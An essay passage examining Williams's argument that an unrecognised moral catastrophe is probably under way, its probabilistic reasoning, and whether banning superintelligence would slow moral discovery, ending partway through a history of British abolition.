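# Ongoing moral catastrophe and the cost of slower moral discovery

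## What an ongoing moral catastrophe is

A moral catastrophe is serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. American slavery and the Holocaust are the standard examples. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) defined the term this way in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* and argued that liberal Western societies, the United States in particular, are probably committing such a wrong now without recognising it. He argued this because nearly every earlier society did so, and because there are so many ways to go gravely wrong that a society is unlikely to have avoided them all.

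Many people already believe that some present practice is an atrocity (the farming of animals, say, or abortion, or the neglect of the world's poorest) and campaign against it. Williams argues that even if any one of them won every campaign and society were arranged exactly as that person thinks best, a moral catastrophe would probably still be taking place, though his claim does not specify what it would be. If he is right, it matters how soon people find out what the wrong is, and anything that slows the search may result in more victims. A decision not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which members of the US Congress have proposed to ban, might slow the search.

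### Three conditions and a benchmark

Williams judges seriousness by the kind of harm, which must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. He allows that some serious wrongs, perhaps including breaking a solemn promise, may not consist in harm at all. The wrong must also be large in scale. A single wrongful execution is a tragedy but falls far short of a moral catastrophe. Finally, responsibility must extend beyond those who give the orders. Williams counts Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced, Germans who took no part in genocide but backed the Nazis for economic or patriotic reasons, and anyone who opposed these evils less actively than they should have. A massacre that a tyrant ordered in secret, and that nobody else could have prevented, would not qualify, however many people it killed.

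Williams's benchmark for scale is a practice that seriously victimises on the order of a million people a year, or that is comparably wrong. The Nazis killed Jews at roughly that rate during the Holocaust. He adds that the Holocaust was evil in further ways, for example as an attempted genocide, so a practice can victimise a million people a year without being fully as bad.

The words "morally comparable" allow for wrongs whose victims are not people. Williams uses pigs as an example. The United States slaughters about 100 million pigs a year. Suppose that a pig is one hundredth as conscious as a human being, and that the wrongness of killing a creature is proportional to how conscious it is. Then the slaughter is equivalent to killing 1 million people a year (100 million × 1/100), which is the benchmark. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and changing them changes the total. If a pig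 is one thousandth as conscious as a human being, the total drops to 100,000, well below the benchmark. If instead every being above some low threshold of consciousness has a full right to life, as Williams notes it might, and pigs are above that threshold, the total is 100 million a year.

The benchmark also fits a country the size of the United States better than it fits most of history. Many past societies had fewer than a million members, and few of those could have wronged a million people in a year. Calling their wrongs catastrophic requires judging scale relative to population, or by an even looser standard.

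Williams describes slavery and the Holocaust as both material and moral catastrophes. The victims suffered the material catastrophe, losing their freedom or their lives, while the perpetrators suffered the moral one. The perpetrators lost what Williams is tempted to call their souls but settles for calling their "moral admirability", and their descendants look back on them with shame. In a footnote about his own family, Williams says he inherited a handbell with a note identifying it as the bell that called slaves to meals before the Civil War. He does not know how his family acquired it.

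This contrast explains why Williams addresses people who may be perpetrators and appeals to their wish not to be. An estimate of the harm from delay, though, must start with the material catastrophe, because each further year of an unrecognised wrong adds victims. It is hard to say whether a society's moral record worsens at the same rate, or how to measure that.

### Doing wrong without knowing it

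All this assumes that people can do grave wrong while sincerely believing they are doing right, which Williams thinks is plainly true. He asks the reader to suppose that some Nazis believed, without cynicism or wilful ignorance, that their actions would improve the human condition in the long run; this belief did not make their actions right.

People can take part in a moral catastrophe because they hold a false moral belief or a false factual one. Williams compares two anti-Semites who both advocate genocide. One believes it is the just punishment for rejecting Jesus, which is a moral mistake. The other believes all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation, which is a factual mistake. Williams thinks neither is much guiltier than the other, since both are engaged in the same project.

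The difference does matter to anyone trying to correct them. Evidence can refute the conspiracy theory, but the belief about punishment calls for moral argument. Many real cases need both. In another of Williams's examples, it is assumed that killing self-aware beings unnecessarily is always wrong. Fishermen could still kill dolphins in good conscience if they didn't know this principle, that dolphins are self-aware, or that certain kinds of fishing net kill them. Moral discovery here means coming to know that an accepted practice is wrong, whether through moral argument or through facts on which the verdict depends.

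An act can be wrong even if the person who did it is not to blame. A nurse who kills a patient by giving them the contents of a mislabelled bottle has done something terrible, but few people would blame her if she had no way to know. Williams applies a version of this distinction to whole ways of life. He says sincerity may reduce the punishment a wrongdoer deserves, but the sincere Nazi's life was still "morally speaking, spectacularly unsuccessful". He cites the philosopher Michael Zimmerman for the contrary view that people never deserve moral condemnation for failing to meet an obligation that the information available to them could not have revealed.

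Williams rejects that view more on intuition than by argument, and the Nazi is an awkward example to base the intuition on. Evidence against Nazi beliefs was plentiful, so most readers will suspect that a real Nazi's ignorance was his own fault, whatever the example stipulates. A stranger case in Williams's paper shows the role of evidence better. The corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, might conceivably serve to let a dominant consciousness in one half give orders to a subordinate consciousness in the other. If so, the United States would contain some 300 million captives whom nobody has tried to help. Williams says that failing to notice them would perhaps be a partial excuse, though maybe not a complete one, because the neurological evidence has been available for decades. By this reasoning, blame increases with how much people could have found out.

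The dispute about blame can stay unsettled for most purposes, because the victims of an innocent mistake lose as much as the victims of a culpable one and have as strong an interest in ending it. But the dispute does affect the definition. Williams uses "responsibility" and "blame" almost interchangeably when he describes how a wrong involves many members of a society. If innocent ignorance removed all responsibility, a wrong that everyone had innocently overlooked could never count as a moral catastrophe, however many people it killed. The responsibility condition makes better sense if responsibility means having taken part in a practice, profited from it or left it unopposed, whether or not anyone deserves blame for that.

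### The realist assumption

Williams writes for fellow moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or wants. He assumes this view without defending it. The assumption matters because if a society's own code were the only standard, a society that lived up to its code could not be in grave moral error. Williams notes that rejecting realism is one way to dismiss every suspected catastrophe at once.

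Even someone who denies that there are objective moral truths has reason to worry about an ongoing moral catastrophe. They can still grant that people hold false beliefs about the world, that people's values conflict with one another, and that people would abandon some of those values if they saw clearly what acting on them involved. The belief in a Jewish conspiracy, for example, was false whatever one thinks about the foundations of ethics. Our society may therefore be violating, on a huge scale, the values that its members would hold on reflection.

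This version of the worry is narrower than Williams's. It covers the slave-owner who would have recoiled had he understood the lives of the people he owned, but not a society that would still endorse slavery after reflecting for as long as it liked. Different societies might also reach different values through reflection, and then there would be no single set of answers to discover. The worry disappears altogether only if existing conventions are beyond criticism, even by the people who hold them.

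### Superintelligence and tool AI

Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work, including moral reasoning. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, similarly describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes such AI as theoretical and places it above artificial general intelligence, the level at which AI would equal human reasoning. Including moral reasoning is important for moral discovery because a system that far surpassed every scientist but reasoned about ethics no better than its makers could supply missing facts but might leave false moral beliefs in place.

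The Statement contrasts superintelligence with "AI tools", which it says may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but it does not define "AI tools". Here, tool AI means AI limited to specific tasks set by people, who judge the results and make the decisions. An example would be a system that reads every published study of pain in fish and tabulates the findings. Biologists would then check the findings, and a fisheries ministry would decide whether to act on them.

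The definition of superintelligence concerns ability, while that of tool AI concerns a role, so some systems fit neither. For example, a program of modest ability that runs a welfare office unsupervised is neither a superintelligence nor a tool in this sense. A ban on superintelligence need not affect tool AI, although a particular law might.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most prominent current attempt at such a law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the US Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a companion bill in the House the next day. Sanders says he worries that a system smarter than humans could act independently of human control. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the prohibition would be permanent. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development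 pause and superintelligence ban*, the ban would apply to AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The bill would also temporarily pause less powerful systems. According to The Standard, the pause in the House version would generally apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Until then, developers could not train or modify these systems. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. But the pause could delay some of the more capable tools along with the other systems it covers.

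The bill is not close to becoming law. Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* on 2 December that the bill had not moved since reaching the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 71,000 signatures according to the Future of Life Institute, asks for something weaker, a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. A conditional ban like this would delay whatever superintelligence might contribute to moral discovery until the conditions were met. Unless a later legislature repealed it, a permanent ban would prevent that contribution altogether, and any wrong that only a superintelligence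 could have uncovered would continue.

### The argument in four steps

The case for counting this as a cost of forgoing superintelligence runs as follows.

1. A moral catastrophe that our society does not recognise is probably under way.
2. Ending it requires discovering it.
3. Slower discovery therefore means more victims.
4. Forgoing superintelligence slows discovery.

If all four steps hold, a ban on superintelligence has victims whom nobody can yet identify, and their losses should be weighed against the dangers the ban would avert. The first three steps follow Williams, who used them to argue that intellectual progress is morally urgent. The fourth is not in his paper, which does not discuss AI.

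Each step can be doubted. Williams may have misjudged how strongly the failings of past societies count as evidence against the present one. A wrongful practice can also die out because something cheaper replaces it, without anyone recognising that it was wrong, and people can recognise a wrong yet continue it for decades. The fourth step depends on a comparison with what people would discover anyway using tool AI, and it assumes that a superintelligence's moral conclusions would be true and that people would have good reason to believe them. The following sections test each step, starting with the claim that a catastrophe is under way.

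## Two arguments that a catastrophe is probably under way

Williams has two arguments for thinking that a moral catastrophe is under way now. The inductive argument relies on the record of past societies. The disjunctive argument relies on the number of ways a society could be gravely wrong, so it would work even for someone who knew no history.

### The inductive argument

Danaher (2019), in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?*, sets the argument out in numbered steps, which come to this:

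1. The members of most past societies were unknowingly complicit in moral catastrophes.
2. The present is probably like the past in this respect.
3. So the members of present societies are probably unknowingly complicit in moral catastrophes too.

The claim about past societies is that they did grave wrong and did not know it. To support the claim of wrongdoing, Williams challenges the reader to name one society, other than our own, that did not systematically oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, did not start unnecessary wars or exploit foreigners, and did not torture criminals, witnesses or prisoners of war as a matter of course. He doubts that there is one. But the test is too easy to fail, since a society fails it by doing any one of these things on almost any scale. A small kingdom that tortured a few dozen suspects a year would fail, yet its wrongdoing would fall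 well short of a catastrophe by his own definition. Still, slavery, conquest and the subjection of women were so common, and so large relative to the societies that practised them, that the claim is hard to deny for most societies.

The ignorance is harder to establish, because it concerns what people were thinking. Williams says he is no historian and is mostly giving his own impression. He points to crusaders and inquisitors who killed and tortured in the name of a God they called good, soldiers proud of spreading civilisation through their empires, aristocrats proud of living off other people's labour, and men who stone their wives or daughters to death and call it a requirement of honour. He argues that no adequate moral theory would condone any of this, but he finds it hard to believe that so many people were only pretending to care about justice and honour. Some were no doubt cynics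 who saw the contradiction and ignored it, but he suspects that many others had horrific blind spots.

Danaher thinks the weaker claim is that the present resembles the past. Williams supports it with the example of the Romans, who congratulated themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. This was real progress, but they still owned slaves, crucified people and conquered their neighbours. Williams thinks that we, like the Romans, can see the moral progress we have made but not how much further we have to go.

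Williams calls it naive, "even un-Copernican", to assume that ours is the first generation to have the true values. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and scientists have since been wary of theories that give the observer a privileged place. Hundreds of generations have thought that they had the right values. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He grants that some generation may one day be the first to get its values right, so he says only that a catastrophe is probable.

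On the Copernican argument, it would be a coincidence if ours were the first generation free of moral catastrophe. Belonging to a later catastrophe-free generation would not be suspicious, because once a society has ended its last catastrophe, every generation after that could be free of them too. If the change had to come in one of ten generations, starting with ours, and was equally likely to come in any of them, the chance that it came in ours would be 10%. With two generations it would be 50%, and with a hundred it would be 1%. The Copernican idea doesn't determine the number of generations, so the argument still needs an independent reason to think that a lot of moral progress remains.

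### Moral progress

An induction from the past fails if something relevant has changed. Nearly every society before the twentieth century lost a large share of its children to disease, but it would be wrong to infer that Denmark does today.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that morality has also changed in a relevant way. In what he calls primitive societies, killings by other people account for an estimated 10% to 30% of all deaths. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Medieval authorities could put people to death for gossip or for stealing cabbages. By modern standards there were no genuine democracies in 1800, and about half the world's countries are democracies now. People once honoured conquerors such as Alexander the Great for acts that would now be called criminal. Huemer thinks these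 changes all move societies towards liberalism, by which he means treating persons as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence.

Huemer's explanation is that people can perceive moral truths, though dimly and to differing degrees. At any time, a few members of a society are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its errors. They tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold influential positions, as writers, professors or politicians, so they move the society slightly closer to the truth, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. Huemer compares this with science. In most centuries, people who trusted their society's experts about the age of the Earth ended up with a false belief, but people who do so now end up with a true one because the experts have a reliable method. He thinks our society's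 moral beliefs also come from a reliable process, so the errors of most past societies do not show that ours is wrong.

If Huemer is right, the base rate has fallen, and a society in our position is less likely to have a catastrophe under way than Rome was. But he doesn't claim that the chance is now close to zero. He expects further progress and says that we perhaps do not quite know how we ought to act. His account also predicts the kind of error that worries Williams, because reformers see only a little past the norms they grew up with. He gives the example of John Locke, who argued for religious toleration in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* but denied it to atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. An error might have no critics at all if recognising it required moving far enough from the accepted view. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a blog post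 that compares Huemer with Williams, describes the improvement as both good and bad news, since people who are still getting better have probably not yet made enough progress to recognise everything they are doing wrong.

Williams's own reply is that a generation which finally has its values right would probably have parents who came close, and that our parents did not. But the first generation free of moral catastrophe has, by definition, parents who lived in one, so our parents' grave errors cannot by themselves show that we are still committing some. The number of such errors and the speed at which people were correcting them matter more. The end of segregation could have left us free of moral catastrophe if it was the last such error, but if there were a dozen, it is unlikely that all of them ended within a lifetime. The United States of the 1950s also treated homosexuality as a crime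 and shut women out of many professions, so segregation was at least not the only serious injustice of the time.

The way moral progress came about gives a better reason to doubt that it is complete. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research group Forethought on whether humanity will come to agree about what is good, attributes much of the decline in discrimination, subjugation and cruelty to the victims themselves, who argued, protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens, people who do not yet exist, and digital minds designed never to complain cannot do any of this. If victims' own campaigns have driven much of the progress so far, the wrongs that remain will tend to be the ones whose victims cannot campaign. Most of the successes Huemer cites, including votes for women and the end of segregation and of empire, concern people who could speak for themselves,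 so they provide little evidence of how well societies deal with victims who can't.

Some things have also become worse. The Forethought essay points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that incarceration has risen enormously. It adds that moral decline is easy to overlook because it is often taboo to say that an accepted change was for the worse. Williams thinks confidence is more naive in a time of accelerating social and technological change than it was for the Romans, whose society changed more slowly. He might be right, since a new practice such as factory farming can reach a vast scale before many people have judged it. However, the correction of old errors may be accelerating too. Huemer says the liberal trend has sped up over the last two centuries, and again over the last fifty years.

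People today also know far more than the Romans did. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Williams's paper distinguishes factual mistakes from wrong justifications. A slave-owner might have believed that slaves could not suffer, or might have known that they suffered and thought it justified. The commenter suggests that people now make the factual mistake less often and should watch their justifications more closely. This is plausible when the victims are human, but less so for fish and insects, because scientists still dispute what they can feel.

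### Judging the past by our own values

Williams and Huemer both judge past societies by present values, which are themselves products of that history. The Forethought essay uses this point against optimists. Values have trivially moved towards modern values, so people who hold modern values will naturally see improvement. The essay suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. People with those values would presumably also see progress when they looked back.

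Huemer thinks the trend is too orderly to be an accident of this kind. It has run in the same direction for centuries, on many issues at once and in nearly every country. It also goes against the biases we would expect from culture and evolution, such as the belief that one's own group matters more than others. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the data are easier to explain if there are no objective moral truths. Realists like Williams think there are such truths, but if something other than the truth of liberal values explains the shift towards them, realists lose Huemer's reason for thinking our society is better placed than Rome.

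The same point threatens Williams's evidence. If our values are merely accidents of history, our condemnation of past societies is suspect, and the induction can't rely on it.

One way to defend the argument would be to claim that a catastrophe is under way even if our values are badly wrong and some past society's were correct. This works only where the past society thought a practice obligatory, not merely permissible. If the inquisitors were right that heretics lead others to eternal torment, a society that tolerates heresy is allowing something terrible on an enormous scale. But if slavery were permissible, a society would still do nothing wrong by not having slaves.

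The induction needs only a few secure moral judgements, such as that slavery, genocide and torture are gravely wrong. Someone can be sure of these and still be unsure about prisons or the treatment of animals, so the doubt is limited. Danaher thinks this limit causes trouble for Williams. He argues that if all moral views are uncertain, so are Williams's remedies, because a freer exchange of moral ideas or a society that changes its rules more easily might itself bring on a catastrophe. But if some moral knowledge is secure, people will hold on to it and use it to restrain reform, leading to more conservative policies than Williams wants. This objection applies to Williams's recommendations and leaves the induction standing, provided that the doubt is partial.

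### Wrongs that people already know about

The induction's conclusion includes the word "unknowingly", but not every grave wrong of the past was committed unknowingly. People have often continued practices they knew, or half knew, were wrong, because they profited from them or saw no way to stop. If many past catastrophes were like this, history supports the claim that our society is doing something terrible, but gives less support to the claim that we don't recognise it. Williams concedes that some wrongdoers were cynics but doesn't estimate how many. Danaher mentions climate change as a current case in which many people see the problem but very few know how to change behaviour enough to solve it.

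Recognition also comes in degrees. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay in the same Forethought series, state that we are living through a moral catastrophe, and cite poverty, conflict, inequality and the suffering of farmed animals. If they are right about the animals, a minority has already made the moral discovery, but society as a whole still does not recognise the wrong. Williams's claim is stronger, because it covers wrongs that would remain even if every cause the reader believes in had succeeded.

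To test Williams's stronger claim, we should consider the societies that past thinkers would have created if they had got their way. If everyone had accepted Locke's *Letter*, his society would still have denied toleration to atheists. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and politics and saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves. These are only two examples, but it is difficult to think of many reformers before 1800 whose complete programme a modern reader would find free of serious wrong. Modern activists have no obvious reason to expect that their programmes will look better to later readers. The induction therefore gives some support to the stronger claim, although the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence that past societies did grave wrong.

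### The disjunctive argument

A disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B or C". It is true if any of its parts is true, so it can be probable even if every part is improbable. Danaher compares this to death, where a person's chance of dying from a given cause may be quite low but their chance of dying from at least one cause is high.

Williams lists seven kinds of mistake a society could be making, most with an American example. He asks what would follow if each suspicion were correct, without claiming that it is.

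- **Who has moral standing**, meaning whose interests count morally for their own sake. Abortion might be as serious as murdering an adult.
- **What is good or bad for those who have standing.** This can be a purely factual mistake. The biologist Richard Dawkins has argued that religious indoctrination can damage children's minds badly enough to count as abuse.
- **What obligations there are besides avoiding harm.** If keeping faith matters about as much as not harming people, the more than 800,000 American couples who divorce each year are breaking very serious promises.
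- **How to weigh people's interests** against one another and against other goods such as freedom. Affirmative action and the redistribution of wealth raise this question.
- **How to prevent and respond to injustice.** By Williams's rough calculation, at least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the country's incarceration rate were as low as that of the United Kingdom, Canada or Mexico.
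- **Which bad situations it is wrong to ignore.** More than a billion people are desperately poor or horribly oppressed, and Americans could help them much more than they do.
- **What we owe to future generations.** Present choices might decide whether humanity spreads across the stars or dies out in a natural disaster within a few centuries.

A society can also go wrong in more than one direction within each area. If opponents of abortion are right about the fetus, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for four decades. If sentience is what matters, the treatment of food animals is probably a catastrophe. For the case where neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, Williams points to the million or so women each year who become pregnant by accident and raise the child, often with great harm to their education, career or marriage. Many presumably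 do so because their culture has taught them that it is right, and in that case the culture has seriously disrupted their lives for no good reason. Similarly, a country may be fighting unjustified wars or failing to rescue people from tyrants, and no level of intervention is sure to avoid both errors.

Williams doesn't regard the list as complete. He suggests that a few syllabi from applied ethics courses would add more entries, and that we may also be wrong about an issue nobody has raised yet.

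To show how such possibilities add up, he supposes that someone considers fifteen independent questions and is 95% confident, on each of them, that current practice is not catastrophically wrong. Independent means that learning the answer to one question would tell them nothing about the others. The probability that practice is free of catastrophe on all fifteen is 0.95 multiplied by itself fifteen times:

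0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

The probability of at least one catastrophic error is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

So a person could be confident that any given practice is not a catastrophe and still have to think it more likely than not (54%) that at least one of them is.

### How dependence changes the result

Much of this depends on assuming that the errors are independent. Without that assumption, we can say only that the probability of at least one error being real is at least that of the likeliest error and at most the sum of all their probabilities. For fifteen errors at 5% each, it can be anywhere from 5% to 75%.

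| How the fifteen errors are related | Chance of at least one | Average number of errors, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Each excludes all the others | 75% | 1 |
| Independent | 54% | 1.4 |
| 10% chance that our moral thinking is generally unsound | 33.5% | 2.2 |
| All stand or fall together | 5% | 15 |

If no two of the errors can occur together, their probabilities add up to 75% (15 × 5%). Williams notes that many possible errors exclude one another. For example, we might be punishing criminals more harshly than they deserve, or more leniently than their victims deserve. He gives this as one reason why his figure is conservative, but the effect is tiny because such errors mostly come in opposing pairs. Suppose that fourteen of the fifteen form seven pairs of opposites, and that the pairs are independent. Each pair then has a 10% chance of containing an error, and the chance of at least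 one error overall is 1 − (0.90⁷ × 0.95), or 54.6%, less than one percentage point above the original 53.7%. The figure would reach 75% only if every error ruled out the other fourteen, so that mistreating animals, for example, would guarantee that nobody was wronging prisoners.

Errors that share a cause have a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that our moral thinking is generally unsound, in which case each error is 32% likely. Otherwise each is 2% likely. Each error still has a 5% chance overall, because 0.10 × 0.32 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.05. If our thinking is unsound, at least one error is almost certain (1 − 0.68¹⁵ ≈ 99.7%). If it is sound, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives a 33.5% chance of at least one error. In the extreme case, where one underlying question settles all fifteen, either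 all the errors are real or none are, and the chance falls to 5%.

History suggests that moral errors share causes. According to Jaime Sevilla's *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, the philosopher Beckstead also argues by induction from past moral mistakes, which he describes as widespread, correlated and biased. The Effective Altruism Forum summary of Williams's paper traces most past atrocities to one fault, too narrow a view of who matters. A society with this fault would probably be wrong about animals, foreigners and future generations at once. So independence is a poor assumption, and 54% is probably too high an estimate of the chance of at least one error from a list of fifteen at 5% each.

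A single fact could also rule out all the errors at once, as the falsity of moral realism would on Williams's view. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that moral catastrophes are impossible for some such reason can be at most 80% confident that one is under way, however many candidates are listed. If each of the fifteen errors still has a 5% chance overall and they are otherwise independent, this person should put the chance of an ongoing catastrophe at just under 50%.

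Dependence does not change the expected number of errors, which is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 in every row of the table. Correlation makes it less likely that there is any catastrophe, but it also means that if there is one, there are probably several. Which row is right should matter a great deal to someone who mainly wants to know whether their society is committing any catastrophe, and less to someone concerned with the expected number of victims, at least if the errors are of similar size.

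### What counts as one error

The Effective Altruism Forum summary lists twelve possible catastrophes and suggests that even a 90% chance of avoiding each would leave low odds of avoiding them all. If the twelve were independent, the chance of at least one would be 72%. But the list has separate entries for factory farming and animal slaughter, which both depend on whether animals matter morally, and for abortion and the natural death of fetuses, which both depend on whether fetuses do. Merging each pair leaves ten entries and lowers the figure to 65%. Giving pigs, hens and salmon separate entries, each with a 10% chance of being real, would instead raise the total without any new evidence. To avoid this, anyone who splits a possible error into several must keep the chance that at least one is real equal to the chance given to the original.

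A commenter on LessWrong, another discussion site, objects to Williams's argument on these grounds, saying that the chances of twelve named evils should not add up to more than the chance of evil overall. Strictly speaking this is wrong, because errors can overlap. For example, fifteen independent chances of 5% add up to 75%, but the chance of at least one is 54%. He also points out that people are bad at estimating small probabilities and do not lower their estimates enough when a possibility is more specific or less likely. A long list can then produce a high total from this habit alone. Another commenter replies that the list was never meant to be complete, and that if the twelve errors are independent, an average confidence of about 94% that each practice is acceptable gives an even chance of a catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't address the complaint that people's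 percentages are unreliable.

The calculation can also run backwards. Someone who starts out 90% sure that no catastrophe is under way could conclude that each of fifteen independent, equally likely errors has a probability of only 0.7%. The individual estimates must be consistent with the overall estimate, but the calculation does not determine which to revise. The inductive argument helps because it provides evidence about the overall probability that does not depend on how anyone divides up the possible errors.

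### Where the 5% comes from

Williams uses 5% as an example and Danaher adopts it for the sake of argument, but neither derives it. If fifteen possible errors are independent, the chance that we are making at least one is 79% at 10% each and 14% at 1% each. At 1% each, it would take 69 possible errors to bring that chance above one half. Williams thinks that a full list would be much longer than fifteen and that some entries deserve more than 5%. That may be true, but the entries on a longer list are likely to overlap more.

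The probability that any one practice is a moral catastrophe also depends on several conditions all holding. For divorce to be a moral catastrophe, it must be wrong for most divorcing couples to break their vows, and the wrong must be comparable to killing or enslaving people. Someone might give the first condition a 20% chance and the second a 5% chance if the first holds, which makes the chance of both only 1%. For abortion, the estimate depends almost entirely on the moral status of the fetus, because killing a person is clearly serious enough. It would be surprising if an overall probability of 5% were right for both practices.

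History gives some reason not to set the chance of error per practice very low. Sevilla reports that Beckstead finds past moral error even where people were very confident, and quotes his conclusion that errors in our moral judgements are "hard to detect and hard to correct". Strong confidence in an accepted practice is therefore weak evidence that it is acceptable, and 99.9% certainty on each of fifteen disputed questions looks excessive. But history does not support 5% either, because the inductive argument is based on a count of societies, and estimating the chance of error per practice requires a count of practices. A society would count as a failure in that argument whether one in twenty of its accepted practices was a catastrophe or one in a thousand, although the chance of error per practice is fifty times higher in the first case. Counting practices would also require deciding where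 one ends and the next begins, which is the same difficulty as before.

### Moral views that condemn the present

Another argument does not require counting errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider today's world from six moral outlooks and find that it contains a catastrophe by the standards of each.

| Moral outlook | What it would condemn in today's world |
|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are eroding |
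| Conservative morality | Most people violate norms of sexual propriety, marriage and birth rates are falling in most countries, and gambling and drug use are common |
| Pro-life ethics | There are over 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred for every homicide |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Easily preventable diseases kill millions of children each year, and immigration restrictions limit freedom and make the world poorer |
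| Environmentalism | People are changing the climate, destroying ecosystems and wiping out species |
| Communism and various forms of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and the alienation of workers prevail |

Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that, on each of these outlooks, the world is deeply flawed, so that it has lost a significant fraction of the value it could have had. They do not claim that, on these outlooks, the world has become worse over time or that its continuing as it is would be worse than extinction. Their standard is looser than Williams's, which requires serious wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. A falling birth rate, for example, might be a great loss even if no one did wrong by having fewer children. The entries on abortion and preventable deaths come closer to Williams's definition.

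The six outlooks object to different things. A conservative and a socialist may both think that something is terribly wrong, but if each believes the other's complaint is mistaken, their agreement is little evidence of a catastrophe. The row on religion combines faiths that contradict one another. If a faith that claims to be the only true one is correct, most people are wrong about religion, because no religion has a majority of the world's population. But at most one such faith can be correct. It is also possible that all six outlooks are mistaken and nothing in the table is a catastrophe. The selection of outlooks may exaggerate the agreement, because people who find the present gravely wrong form movements and write manifestos, while people who find it acceptable rarely do.

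If moral realism is true, the disagreement shows that many people hold false beliefs about grave matters. For example, either people who regard abortion as mass killing or people who regard it as harmless are badly wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show that existing practice is wrong. If a practice is permitted and its critics are mistaken, the error is in their beliefs and may harm few people.

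The table is more useful as a test of confidence. To believe that no catastrophe is under way, a person has to reject all six outlooks, or at least deny that what they condemn is serious wrongdoing. Suppose that someone gives 70% credence to a moderate outlook on which nothing in the table is catastrophic, and divides the other 30% among outlooks on which something is. Their probability of a catastrophe should then be at least 30%, however they count errors. To raise it above one half, they would have to lose much of their confidence in the moderate outlook, or think it fairly likely that there is a wrong which none of these outlooks has identified. The table lists only existing complaints, so it can't provide evidence of an unidentified wrong. The case for one has to rest on the record of earlier societies that did not see their own wrongs.

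## How past moral errors were recognised and ended

A slower search for an unrecognised wrong produces more victims only if finding the wrong sooner would have ended it sooner. People sometimes continue a practice for decades after learning that it is wrong, and in those cases earlier discovery helps the victims less. Williams treats recognising a wrong and changing society to stop it as separate tasks. He adds that a wrong is not recognised just because one person somewhere knows the truth. In his dolphin example, the killing would continue until philosophers, scientists and engineers combined what they knew and convinced the fishermen, or a legislature that could regulate fishing.

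The end of a moral error can be divided into four stages: somebody states the case against the practice, many people accept it, the law changes, and the practice stops. The first two belong to moral discovery, and the last two to what Williams calls implementation. The stages can overlap or come in a different order, as they did in the two cases below, Atlantic slavery and the criminalisation of sex between men.

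### Atlantic slavery

Arguments against slavery are far older than the Atlantic slave trade. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned the owning of human beings in a sermon around 380. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They asked whether their readers would want to be slaves themselves, and compared buying a slave with buying stolen goods. The protest passed through three levels of Quaker meeting, and the highest declined to give a judgment. Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

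Even so, Quakers moved against slavery earlier than most churches. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about British abolitionism, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that Quakers were uneasy about wealth and hostile to violence, and that their lack of a fixed theology gave dissenters more room to speak. Giving up slaves began as a test of purity within the group, and Quakers didn't set out to persuade everyone else until around the time of the American Revolution.

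In 1787 a small group, most of them Quakers, founded a society in London to end the British slave trade. Support grew quickly. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), a post on a history of philanthropy blog, describes many pamphlets, poems and sermons, petitions from local groups across the country, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. In 1792 Parliament received more than 500 petitions, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. Then a conservative reaction to the French Revolution stalled the campaign, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. In 1833 it passed an act ending slavery in most British colonies, but required most of the freed people to keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, until 1838.

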